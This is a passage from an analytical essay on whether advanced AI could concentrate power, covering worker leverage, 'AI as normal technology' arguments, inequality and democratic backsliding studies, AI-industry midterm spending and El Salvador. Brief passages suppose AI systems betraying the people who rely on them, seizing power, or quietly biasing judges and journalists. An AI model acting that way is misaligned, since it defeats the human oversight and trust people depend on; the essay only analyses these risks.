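People would lose power this way only if AI could replace human work very broadly, including physical and military work. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as the share of tasks that only humans can do falls towards zero. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, that share drops sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover. A small amount of work that AI could never do might therefore make a large difference to wages. Higher wages would not restore everyone's leverage, though, if only a few specialists could do the remaining work. Rising wages in the early years would not disprove the argument either, because wages rise before they collapse in the simplified version that Kulveit and his colleagues present.

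The argument also depends on a small group owning most of what produces wealth in an economy run by AI. Carvalho thinks AI companies would have much less power if anyone could build and run highly capable AI cheaply. He considered this more likely after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost model that performed about as well as leading American ones. But he argues that elites could still stop needing workers, no matter how many companies sold AI.

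Cheap access to AI would not give people much leverage by itself. Someone who can run a capable AI system at home has a useful tool, but the powerful have their own and do not need hers. She would be in a stronger position if she owned land, computing power or shares in the companies that used AI. This premise therefore depends most on who owns these scarcer things, and their ownership could be concentrated even if AI itself were widely available.

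The last premise is that democratic institutions depend on people's leverage. If people gained votes and schools mainly because rulers needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they could lose them when that need ended, though the institutions might survive if they arose mainly because enough people came to believe in equal rights. Drago and Laine give some of the credit to Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, and they expect AI to make societies richer still. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that ideas and wealth would not protect people for long without leverage. No country has yet fully tested this, since even oil states, which come closest, need some people to extract the oil.

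## The case that power will stay spread out

Power may stay spread out if AI enters working life slowly enough for people to adjust. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity is, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their essay is about AI's effects in general, but much of its reasoning applies to extreme power concentration.

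In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the concentration of power and resources as something to prevent, often by making powerful AI more widely available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI changes society only when people put it to use, which takes much longer than inventing it. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product, and users then have to learn what it is good for. Organisations may also have to reorganise, or legislators change the law, before the product makes much difference. A better model does little to speed up these later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

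If they are right, a power grab would be harder and citizens would be less likely to lose their leverage. A president cannot command robots that the army hasn't bought, and a government cannot fund itself by taxing AI until AI does much of the economy's work. Courts, voters and legislators would have many chances to step in along the way.

People disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted now. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a leading AI company, says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023. It also says that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in two. But *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only a small minority of firms had adopted AI, mostly larger ones and those in knowledge-intensive industries.

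Narayanan and Kapoor think the more impressive figures for AI use don't distinguish between having access to it and relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

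These findings are compatible because many employees can use AI for small tasks while few firms reorganise around it. Reorganisation matters more for power, since an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot still has her job. All the figures are for AI systems weaker than today's.

The best reply is that future AI might remove the obstacles that have slowed other technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate, argues that highly capable systems might adapt to the organisations that use them, learn on the job and solve the problems that delayed their introduction. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but adopting such a system might be more like hiring a capable new employee, which requires little change. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes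 AI like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that adoption will be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They are discussing cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same is true of some power grabs. 80,000 Hours suggests that a company or country with a strong lead in hacking might disable or take over many military AI systems at once. This would require the military to have adopted those systems, but the attacker would not need anyone's permission to use its own AI.

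Slow adoption therefore does more to prevent the loss of leverage, because that requires change across the whole economy, than to stop a small group that already has what it needs to take power.

### Work that still needs people

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today, but people and organisations still control it, and more and more jobs consist of directing and checking it. Employers would then still depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor think rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely. They report that the journalist Derek Thompson, who is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers, agrees with them about work because the American economy still looks fairly ordinary.

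*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this can last. People turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but they may have nothing to turn to once machines can do mental work too. Jobs supervising AI might be too few to preserve most workers' bargaining power. If 100 people could oversee the AI that replaced 10,000 employees, those 100 might be able to bargain with their employer, but the other 9,900 could not.

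*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, gives a different reason to doubt that people would lose their leverage quietly. It argues that fear of AI and the existing imbalance between employers and employees are likely to provoke strong resistance and might get workers to organise. If governments don't respond with measures such as redistribution or protected jobs, people who have lost work or independence could form a movement directly against AI companies. Workers might act while employers still need them, rather than wait to be replaced, as is often assumed in the leverage argument.

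The paper acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, but predicts that more capable systems will provoke a stronger response. Those systems would also make strikes less costly to employers, so workers would have to organise faster than their work lost value. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual workers, whom AI would probably replace later than other workers, might gain leverage at first, and that people could use this period to strengthen institutions. This gives her hope, particularly if better AI helps people see what is coming.

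### Rival developers

Even very powerful AI might not give anyone control if several developers had it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that rivals, especially states, can match the strongest systems within months. The main techniques are well known, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes it possible to control nuclear weapons. 80,000 Hours adds that if AI only weakly speeds up its own improvement, no developer could gain and keep a big lead.

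How long a lead has to last depends on what someone wants to do with it. A few months would be far too short for what 80,000 Hours calls "outgrowing the world", in which one country or company grows faster than everyone else until it has almost all the world's resources. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would take almost 25 years to reach 99% of world output. Even if its economy doubled every year, it would take between eight and nine years.

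A power grab might need much less time. If AI is improving very quickly, a developer six months ahead may have far more capable systems than its closest rival, and could use them before the rival caught up. Whether a lead is long enough for a power grab therefore depends partly on how fast AI is improving.

Developers that compete with each other may also depend on the same suppliers. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He also sees AI as a normal technology, but he worries that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate cloud computing, are expanding into the other three layers. They might favour some developers when allocating computing power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) fears that a handful of private companies are coming to decide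 who can work on the most advanced AI, and that people accept this in the name of safety.

Competition between companies also does little to restrain a government that buys from all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who recognize the danger from governments, argue that preventing dangerous AI from spreading would eventually require officials to decide which models people could release, and to keep tightening the rules as AI improved. This would give a few officials the kind of control that people fear could lead to a power grab.

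Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals and power companies would need better defences against hacking, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would need to screen orders more carefully. But they admit that this requires many public bodies to work together and that the American government is not good at it. A government that struggles to pay for cyber defences may also struggle to restrain a president or a rich company. They argue that society can build adequate checks, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will.

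### Powerful people with something to lose

Nearly everyone has a reason to oppose extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today. Qureshi pressed this objection hardest in the 80,000 Hours interview. Billionaires could lose their influence, politicians could lose their offices, and companies behind in AI could lose their place in the market. These people have money, lawyers and access to the press, and they can act without first organising millions of strangers.

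Hadshar's main reply is that they may fail to coordinate. Today's checks developed over centuries and work at human speed, so a sudden burst of AI progress could leave institutions no time to respond. Even if change were slower, people might not understand it because events were too complicated, their AI was worse than that of the people gaining power, or those people were deliberately confusing them. Voters might care more about higher state payments or rights for AI systems than about who controlled the army's AI.

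She added that powerful actors already behave in ways that seem against their common interest. AI companies are racing to build highly capable systems first, and the United States is seeking dominance in AI even though this encourages other countries to race too. 80,000 Hours warns that fear of losing power could cause a scramble for it. Someone who thinks a rival is about to take control may try to take it first, even if they would prefer that nobody did.

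Hadshar's point about speed is convincing for a power grab that takes weeks, but much less so for changes that take twenty years. In the slower case, her argument depends on people staying confused, which is harder to believe of billionaires and ministers who have their own expert staff and good AI.

A bigger problem with relying on these people is that, while they have a strong reason to resist a single ruler, they have less reason to resist an oligarchy that includes them. If a few thousand rich and well-connected people agreed to share power, they could protect themselves from each other while everyone else lost any say. The argument is therefore much stronger against one-person rule than against gradual concentration.

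### AI in the hands of citizens and watchdogs

AI could also help people resist attempts to concentrate power. Reporters could search thousands of contracts for signs of corruption, and a small court could analyse evidence that would once have required a large staff. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might make governments more transparent and make it easier to learn what large numbers of people want, which could allow more direct democracy.

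Hadshar expects AI to make finding the truth much easier, but told 80,000 Hours that she still expects a large gap between the powerful and everyone else, partly because companies and governments have far more data. Developers may also have stronger commercial and military reasons to improve other abilities first. If they do, better tools for understanding events could arrive after the changes people needed them for.

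Watchdogs don't always need AI as good as that of the people they watch. A court that can demand a company's records may learn more with an ordinary model than a journalist who has an excellent model but can't see the records. Much of AI's benefit to watchdogs therefore depends on disclosure laws and on whether anyone enforces them.

Qureshi also doubted that people would let AI mislead them. She cited research co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still got their news from established outlets and were harder to fool than many feared. She thought people would be especially suspicious of an AI system's claims about its own developer. Hadshar answered that people have learned to trust much of what they read online, and that they may have to rely on AI as the amount of information grows. She worries more about bias that is hard to notice, particularly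 if it affects judges and journalists, than about AI so biased that nobody uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain a decisive advantage in judgement or persuasion. They predict that it will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In chess, a computer gains a great deal from calculating more moves. They think forecasting is different because skilled teams can already use most of the available information, and the rest of the outcome is largely unpredictable.

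If they are right, a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could not easily outwit everyone else. But their prediction about persuasion does not cover plotters who convince soldiers that a coup has already succeeded, because these plotters need to deceive soldiers about events but don't have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

### Distrust of AI as a deterrent

80,000 Hours points out that fears about misaligned AI could also make people less willing to attempt a power grab, since the AI they depended on might turn against them, and could limit AI's economic effects by discouraging companies from using it.

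The earlier model of a plotter's decision shows how much this might matter. If failure is four times as bad as success is good, he acts only if his chance of success is above 80%. Suppose he puts that chance at 90%, but then decides there is a 20% chance that his AI would betray him even if the plan worked. His chance of succeeding and keeping power falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so he no longer acts.

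This protects people only if the plotter recognises the danger. The protection would also disappear if researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient. That would reduce the risk of AI systems seizing power, but it would remove one reason for a human plotter to hold back.

### What recent progress has changed

Recent progress has most weakened the argument that AI may not become very capable. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could keep improving itself, but models have since become much better at software and research work. They don't think self-improvement would remove the obstacles to using AI, but they concede that if it happens, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. The claim that no developer could gain a lasting lead is more vulnerable, because it depends directly on self-improvement being weak.

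The argument that adoption will be slow has held up better, because improved test results don't show that ministries and armies have reorganised around AI. The argument that powerful people will resist has also held up better, because their reasons for resisting don't depend on how capable AI is, although their chance of success may. More capable AI gives watchdogs better tools, but also more to keep up with. Distrust of AI remains a plausible deterrent as long as developers cannot guarantee that their systems will follow instructions.

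These arguments also depend on one another, because slow adoption gives workers more time to organise, rivals more time to catch up, and courts more time to learn what AI can do. If adoption is fast, several of these protections could fail at the same time, so having many reasons for optimism is less reassuring than it seems.

### Questions that divide the three views

The three views differ partly because people expect different answers to these factual questions:

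- How far ahead will the leading developer get, and for how long? A large lead would support the fear of a power grab, while close competition would make it more likely that power stays spread out.
- How soon will armies and governments rely on AI for work that people could refuse to do? A long delay would give people time to write and test rules about whom the AI must obey.
- How much work will still need people, and how many of them? In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but put the equivalent date for automating all occupations at 2116.
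- Will governments keep listening to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need? If they will, people could lose their economic leverage without losing their political power.
- Can a small group seize power where courts, elections and the army's loyalties are still sound? If it can, healthy institutions offer less protection than optimists hope.
- Will voters, judges and journalists have good enough AI, and enough information, to notice a dangerous concentration of power while they can still stop it?
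- Will today's powerful people unite against a usurper, or will enough of them accept a share of power?

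## Does economic inequality make democracies easier to overthrow?

Economic inequality gives the rich more reason to accept the end of democracy. A poor majority can vote to tax the rich and share out the money. The more unequal the country, the more the majority gains from high taxes, and the more the rich would save by ending elections. Carles Boix made this argument in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a related version in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

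### What a poor majority would vote for

Suppose that 90% of people are poor and earn the same as each other, while the other 10% are rich and also earn the same as each other. Measure every income against the mean, so that the mean is 1. The government taxes everyone at the same rate, t, and pays the money back in equal amounts. Taxation also wastes some income, because people work less or hide what they earn. If the waste is t²/2, each person gets back t − t²/2, and a poor person who earns y ends up with

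(1 − t) × y + t − t²/2.

Raising the tax rate slightly costs a poor voter y in tax and brings her 1 − t in extra payments, per unit of increase. She wants the rate to rise until the two are equal, at t = 1 − y. Since the poor are the majority, they get the rate they want.

| | More equal country | Less equal country |
|---|---|---|
| Poor person's income | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rich person's income | 2.8 | 5.5 |
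| Tax rate the poor choose | 20% | 50% |
| Payment to each person | 0.18 | 0.375 |
| Poor person's income afterwards | 0.82 | 0.625 |
| Rich person's income afterwards | 2.42 | 3.125 |
| Loss to each rich person | about 14% | about 43% |

The poor gain 25% from this in the less equal country but only 2.5% in the more equal one, so the rich in the more equal country have little to fear from them.

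The rich have more reason to stage a coup when they stand to lose more under democracy. In the earlier model of a plotter's decision, the threshold for acting was L / (G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. Here, G is the loss that the rich would avoid by ending democracy. If a failed coup would cost them half their income, they need a 79% chance of success in the more equal country but only 54% in the less equal one, even if the courts and the army are equally strong in both.

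The poor majority could try to prevent a coup by promising to keep taxes low. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that such promises are hard to believe, because the majority can raise taxes again once the danger has passed.

The result depends heavily on how much income is lost to waste when it is taxed. If the waste were twice as large, the poor in the less equal country would choose a tax rate of 25% instead of 50%, and the rich would lose about 22% instead of 43%. For this reason, Boix argues that democracy is safer where the rich can easily move their money abroad. Voters there know that a high tax would drive the money away, so the rich have less to fear from them.

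Taxes on the profits from AI might be wasteful in this sense. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes modelling by International Monetary Fund researchers of how AI might affect British households. In their model, a 15% tax on income from capital limited inequality but reduced total household income by more than twice the revenue it raised. If that is right, voters might choose a low tax even in a very unequal country. The rich would then have less reason to attack democracy, but the inequality would remain.

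### Where the theory runs into trouble

Voters don't seem to behave as the example predicts. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the richest tenth receive 47% of income before income tax in the United States and 36% in Britain. If everyone else is counted as the poor majority, the formula gives a tax rate of 41% for the United States and 29% for Britain. But Britain collects a larger share of its national income in tax than the United States does. People vote on many things besides taxes, and some think the rich deserve their money or hope to become rich themselves.

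Ben Ansell and David Samuels think the theory is mistaken about whom the rich fear. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), they argue that newly rich groups, such as nineteenth-century factory owners, worried more about rulers who could seize their property than about poor voters, so they wanted parliaments and courts for protection. Growing income inequality can therefore accompany pressure for democracy if it comes from a new class getting rich outside the government.

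On this account, today's technology billionaires might defend courts against a president who threatened their companies. But they would need courts less if they could protect their property by allying with the president, or if they were in charge themselves.

History only partly supports the tax theory. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined each move to or from democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found conflict between the rich and the poor over resources in just over half of the moves to democracy, but such conflict drove less than a third of the moves back to dictatorship. Many democracies that failed in those years did so for other reasons, such as rivalry within the elite or soldiers' own grievances.

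Christian Houle's *Inequality and Democracy* (2009) found in data from 1960 to 2000 that unequal democracies were more likely to break down, but that inequality had no clear effect on whether dictatorships became democratic. He suggests that in a dictatorship, inequality makes the poor want democracy more but also makes the rich resist it harder, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In a democracy, the poor already have the vote, so inequality only increases the resistance of the rich.

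Houle measured inequality by the share of industrial income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If AI reduced workers' share of total income, his measure would rise almost by definition. But his data come from economies in which firms needed most of their workers, so they are weak evidence about an economy in which firms don't need them.

### Inequality and democratic backsliding

Coups have become a less common way for democracies to fail, and elected leaders who weaken the checks on their own power have become a bigger threat. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, compared 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020 to find what those with such leaders had in common. They counted a country as backsliding if experts judged that its leader had weakened both the institutions that restrain leaders, such as courts, and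 the ability of voters and the press to restrain them. They found 23 episodes of backsliding in 22 countries, which lasted nine years on average.

The simplest model uses only the Gini coefficient, measured after taxes and benefits on a scale from 0 to 100. It predicts a 4% chance of backsliding in a given year for a country as equal as Sweden, which has a Gini of 26.4. The predicted chance is 8.4% for the United States, with a Gini of 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

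These percentages are the chance that a country is in the middle of an episode in a given year, not the chance that one begins. The data cover 1,922 country-years (one country observed for one year), and a new episode began in only about one of every 84. Most very unequal democracies go through most years without any backsliding.

Still, inequality predicts backsliding better than national income, the other economic factor that Rau and Stokes tested. A rise from the median to the 75th percentile of inequality is associated with more than twice as much added risk as an equivalent fall in the national income ranking. Older democracies used to be much safer from coups, but a democracy's age makes no visible difference to its risk of backsliding, so the United States cannot count on its long history to protect it.

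When the model includes inequality, national income and the year, it can compare a country-year with backsliding to one without and assign the higher risk to the one with backsliding about four times out of five. That makes it useful for ranking countries by risk, but not for predicting when a particular democracy will backslide.

The study is much less informative about coups, because Rau and Stokes left out democracies that ended in coups. They describe the older research on inequality and coups as mixed. So the evidence that inequality helps elected leaders weaken a democracy is stronger than the evidence that it helps soldiers or a company overthrow one.

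### Could something else explain the link?

Rau and Stokes ran more than 100 versions of their analysis and found the same pattern throughout. They tried four sources for the Gini coefficient, replaced income with wealth, left out the United States and used a slightly different list of backsliding countries. The result is therefore unlikely to come from one odd choice of method. But the versions mostly reuse the same small set of episodes, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent tests would.

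The most demanding version of the analysis compares each country with itself at other times, and tests whether it was more likely to backslide in years when its inequality was higher. The link with inequality remains, so it can't be explained by things about a country that stay the same, such as its geography or colonial past. The comparison doesn't rule out things that change along with inequality. For example, a decline in unions over twenty years might make a country's wages more unequal and also weaken its ability to resist an abusive leader.

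Backsliding might also cause inequality rather than result from it, since a leader who controls the courts can enrich his friends. Rau and Stokes think this is unlikely to explain their result. Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador weakened democracy while incomes became more equal. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi have favoured more generous spending than competing right-wing parties.

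A slower kind of reverse causation is harder to rule out. Rich people may have spent decades getting taxes cut and regulators weakened before any leader openly attacked the courts. In that case, a loss of political equality would have come first and caused both the income gap and the backsliding.

Some of the inequality figures are also unreliable. Household surveys miss much of the income of the very rich because they rely on self-reporting. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues score countries from 0 to 20 on how openly they publish data on inequality. The United States and Britain each get 15.5, but Türkiye gets 3 and Thailand 3.5. Random errors in such data would usually make a real link look weaker than it is. More worryingly, the errors may not be random, because governments that escape scrutiny may also publish worse figures.

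Wealth is even harder to measure. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation, describes several methods. One uses tax returns on the estates of people who have died, but these now cover far fewer Americans because the law exempts larger estates than before. Another estimates wealth from the income that people's assets earn. If a taxpayer reports $200 in interest, a researcher who assumes a 2% return will estimate that she owns $10,000, while one who assumes 4% will estimate $5,000. A wrong assumption about rich people's returns can therefore greatly change their estimated share of wealth.

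Schechtl (2025) considers research on inequality and backsliding inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries and measures income rather than wealth. He compares the 50 American states because they share a constitution and differ less than countries do. His criticism about income applies less to Rau and Stokes, who found that the share of wealth held by the richest 1% predicted backsliding slightly better than any of their income measures.

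### Resentment, polarisation and distrust

Rau and Stokes describe backsliding in which voters who feel left behind elect a leader who promises to take on the elite. Under the tax theory, rich people would instead be behind it, trying to stop the poor from voting for high taxes. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Stokes writes that many people became disenchanted when globalisation didn't deliver the prosperity they had been promised, and listened to politicians who told them that the old parties did not care about them.

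Left-wing politicians can gain support by directing resentment at the rich, and right-wing politicians can do so by directing it at immigrants or minorities. But resentment alone doesn't explain why voters would let a leader attack the courts, since a government can help poor people without doing that.

Polarisation may link inequality to democratic backsliding. People who despise the other party may tolerate a leader who breaks the rules because they think letting the other side win would be worse. Rau and Stokes found that polarisation strongly predicts backsliding and tends to be higher where inequality is higher. Inequality still predicted backsliding after they accounted for polarisation, so it probably contributes in other ways too.

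Inequality may make democracies easier to overthrow partly by increasing distrust. People who think the economy is unfair may conclude that the courts, the legislature and even elections serve the same elite. A leader can then claim that attacking these institutions does little harm because they are already corrupt. Confidence in American political institutions has fallen for about fifty years, and Rau and Stokes cite research suggesting that growing inequality may be part of the reason.

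Researchers still need to work out exactly how inequality leads to backsliding. Comparing countries can show that resentment or distrust fits the pattern, but not what voters were thinking. The answer matters for policy because a generous welfare state might help if the main problem is anger at unfairness, but if it is polarisation, more money for poor people might do little while the parties still hate each other.

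If a head of state used AI to stage a coup, inequality could have helped put him in office by making voters more willing to support a leader who attacks the checks on his power. Such a leader need not be rich or serve the rich.

If AI raised the American Gini coefficient from 38.4 to 50, Rau and Stokes's simplest model would put the risk of being in an episode of democratic backsliding at about 17% a year, roughly double the current figure. This rough calculation assumes that inequality causes backsliding, that inequality created by AI would have the same effect as earlier inequality, and that governments would not respond in new ways. Each assumption could be wrong, so the figure illustrates the possible scale of the effect and is not a forecast.

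### How unequal the world is now

Wealth is much more concentrated than income, both worldwide and in the rich countries where most leading AI companies are based. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the same report, gives the world figures for 2025. The country figures are for 2024.

| Share held by | World | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10%, income | 53% | 47% | 36% |
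| Poorest 50%, income | 8% | 13% | 21% |
| Richest 10%, wealth | about 75% | 70% | 57% |
| Richest 1%, wealth | 37% | 35% | 21% |
| Poorest 50%, wealth | 2% | 1% | 5% |

About 56,000 adults own more wealth than the poorest half of the world's adults, some 2.8 billion people. Billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, compared with 3.4% for the poorest half. The poorest half started with so little that their gain in money terms is small.

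The income gap in the United States has stayed wide but has not grown much lately. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues find that the gap between the richest tenth and the poorest half barely changed between 2014 and 2024. Their income shares for 2024 imply that the average person in the richest tenth earned 17 to 18 times as much as the average person in the poorest half. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* puts the top tenth's share of income at its highest since 2000, but finds that inequality changed little between 2019 and 2024.

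Global inequality, however, has fallen by some measures. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) measures inequality by what people spend instead of what they earn. In 2000, the richest tenth of the world spent about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half. By 2025 this had fallen to 18 times, mainly because China, and later India, grew much faster than rich countries.

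The World Inequality Lab nevertheless says that global income inequality is increasing. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Lab's own figures show inequality falling by one measure and rising by another. From 1980 to 2025, the poorest half's share of income rose from 6% to 8%, while the richest tenth's rose from 52% to 53%. The average income in the richest tenth was therefore about 43 times the average in the poorest half in 1980, and about 33 times in 2025. But the share of the richest 0.1% also rose, from 6% to 8%.

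Inequality within countries probably matters more for the survival of democracy than inequality between them. Rising incomes in India are unlikely to comfort an American factory worker who feels left behind. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find that inequality within countries has, on average, stayed about the same since 2000. In India, the top tenth's share of spending fell from about 40% to 35%, yet Rau and Stokes classify the country as backsliding under Modi. One country can't refute an average link between inequality and backsliding, but India shows that a more equal distribution doesn't always prevent it.

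### What money buys in a working democracy

Rich people have little need to overthrow a democracy if they can get what they want from it. This could be another reason unequal countries don't tax the rich as heavily as the simple example predicts.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of the question. They compared what different groups wanted with what the government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Once they had accounted for the views of well-off people and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference.

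Average citizens could still get their way, because they often wanted the same things as the well-off, and then both groups won or lost together. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, examined the same proposals and found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of them. The rich got their preferred result in 53% of these cases and the middle class in 47%. If that is right, the rich have only a modest advantage.

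Gilens and Page's "rich" were also people at the 90th percentile of income, who are closer to successful lawyers than to billionaires. A survey of this group would not show whether a handful of billionaires have far more influence or fail to get what they want. Well-off people may also influence legislators without giving them money, because legislators who mix mainly with well-off people may adopt their views. World Inequality Lab's *Political Cleavages* reports that few legislators in France, Britain and the United States have ever come from manual jobs, and that the share has fallen in recent decades.

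Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that the rich can outbid ordinary people for influence over politicians and the media. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a partial test of this, because people who had made money from AI spent heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation.

### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

The main opponent of strict regulation was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's biggest backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife Anna. Public First, a rival network with close ties to Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1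 million.

Leading the Future's lead committee told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million and spent $11.0 million between August and December 2025. According to NOTUS, the group said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of that year. The larger figure includes nonprofit organisations. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, notes that the group's affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't fully check the claim.

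NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that by the end of the campaign Public First had spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. The tracker gives a lower figure for Leading the Future, $37.3 million, because it counts only independent expenditures, which are mainly ads for or against candidates.

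A large part of the money went into a single congressional primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although by NDTV Profit's figures his side spent more: Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and the industry-backed Leading the Future spent about $8 million to stop him.

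The fight also hurt the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. They had leverage because AI researchers are scarce and their employer needs them.

After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Voters had turned against data centres and were worried about their jobs, so open support from an AI company could hurt a candidate. Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and spent $5.2 million on her, according to Citation Needed. Of the support for her, $2.51 million came from a committee that had reported no donations by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).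 Graham lost, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, 41 of whom won, while Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won. The difference is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, almost four times as much as the two AI networks combined. About $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Heavy spending may not be enough to beat voters, at least when they care about an issue and know who is paying.

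However, money can also affect which laws politicians write. A politician who has seen what happened to Bores might avoid writing a similar law, and the threat costs nothing as long as the money stays in the bank. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in mid-2026. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks that members of Congress will now fear voters more than this kind of spending. That seems right as long as voters keep paying attention.

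Donors can't rely on the people they help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders opposed. But a donor who wants to prevent regulation doesn't need every ally to be loyal. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually stop one. The power to block bills matters most for gradual concentration of power, because a company that is already growing richer and more powerful may only need Congress to do nothing.

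## Does democratic backsliding open the way to a power grab?

Congress can help a president or a company gain power by doing nothing. In many cases of democratic backsliding, the courts and the legislature stay in place but stop restraining the leader. *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, describes how elected leaders bring this about through laws, court rulings and referendums, a process she calls executive aggrandizement. These leaders also tilt elections well before anyone votes, for example by keeping rivals off the ballot, and rely less on election-day fraud than leaders did during the Cold War. Because each step can be legal or nearly legal, opponents may never have a single outrage to rally against.

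### How a leader removes the checks

In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. A few months later it forced many older judges to retire. The constitution banned presidents from serving two terms in a row, but the new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could stand again, and the electoral tribunal accepted his candidacy. He won easily in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

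Journalists came under pressure at the same time. In 2022, the research group Citizen Lab reported finding Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists, but the government denied responsibility. The next year *El Faro*, a news site known for investigating Bukele, moved its legal base to Costa Rica. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that El Salvador's democracy score fell between 2019 and 2021 at a speed almost never seen outside a military coup.

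Bukele could replace the judges only because he controlled the legislature, and he could run for re-election only because the new judges allowed it. It is hard to say which of these steps, if any, turned backsliding into a power grab, especially since most voters supported him after his crackdown on gangs.

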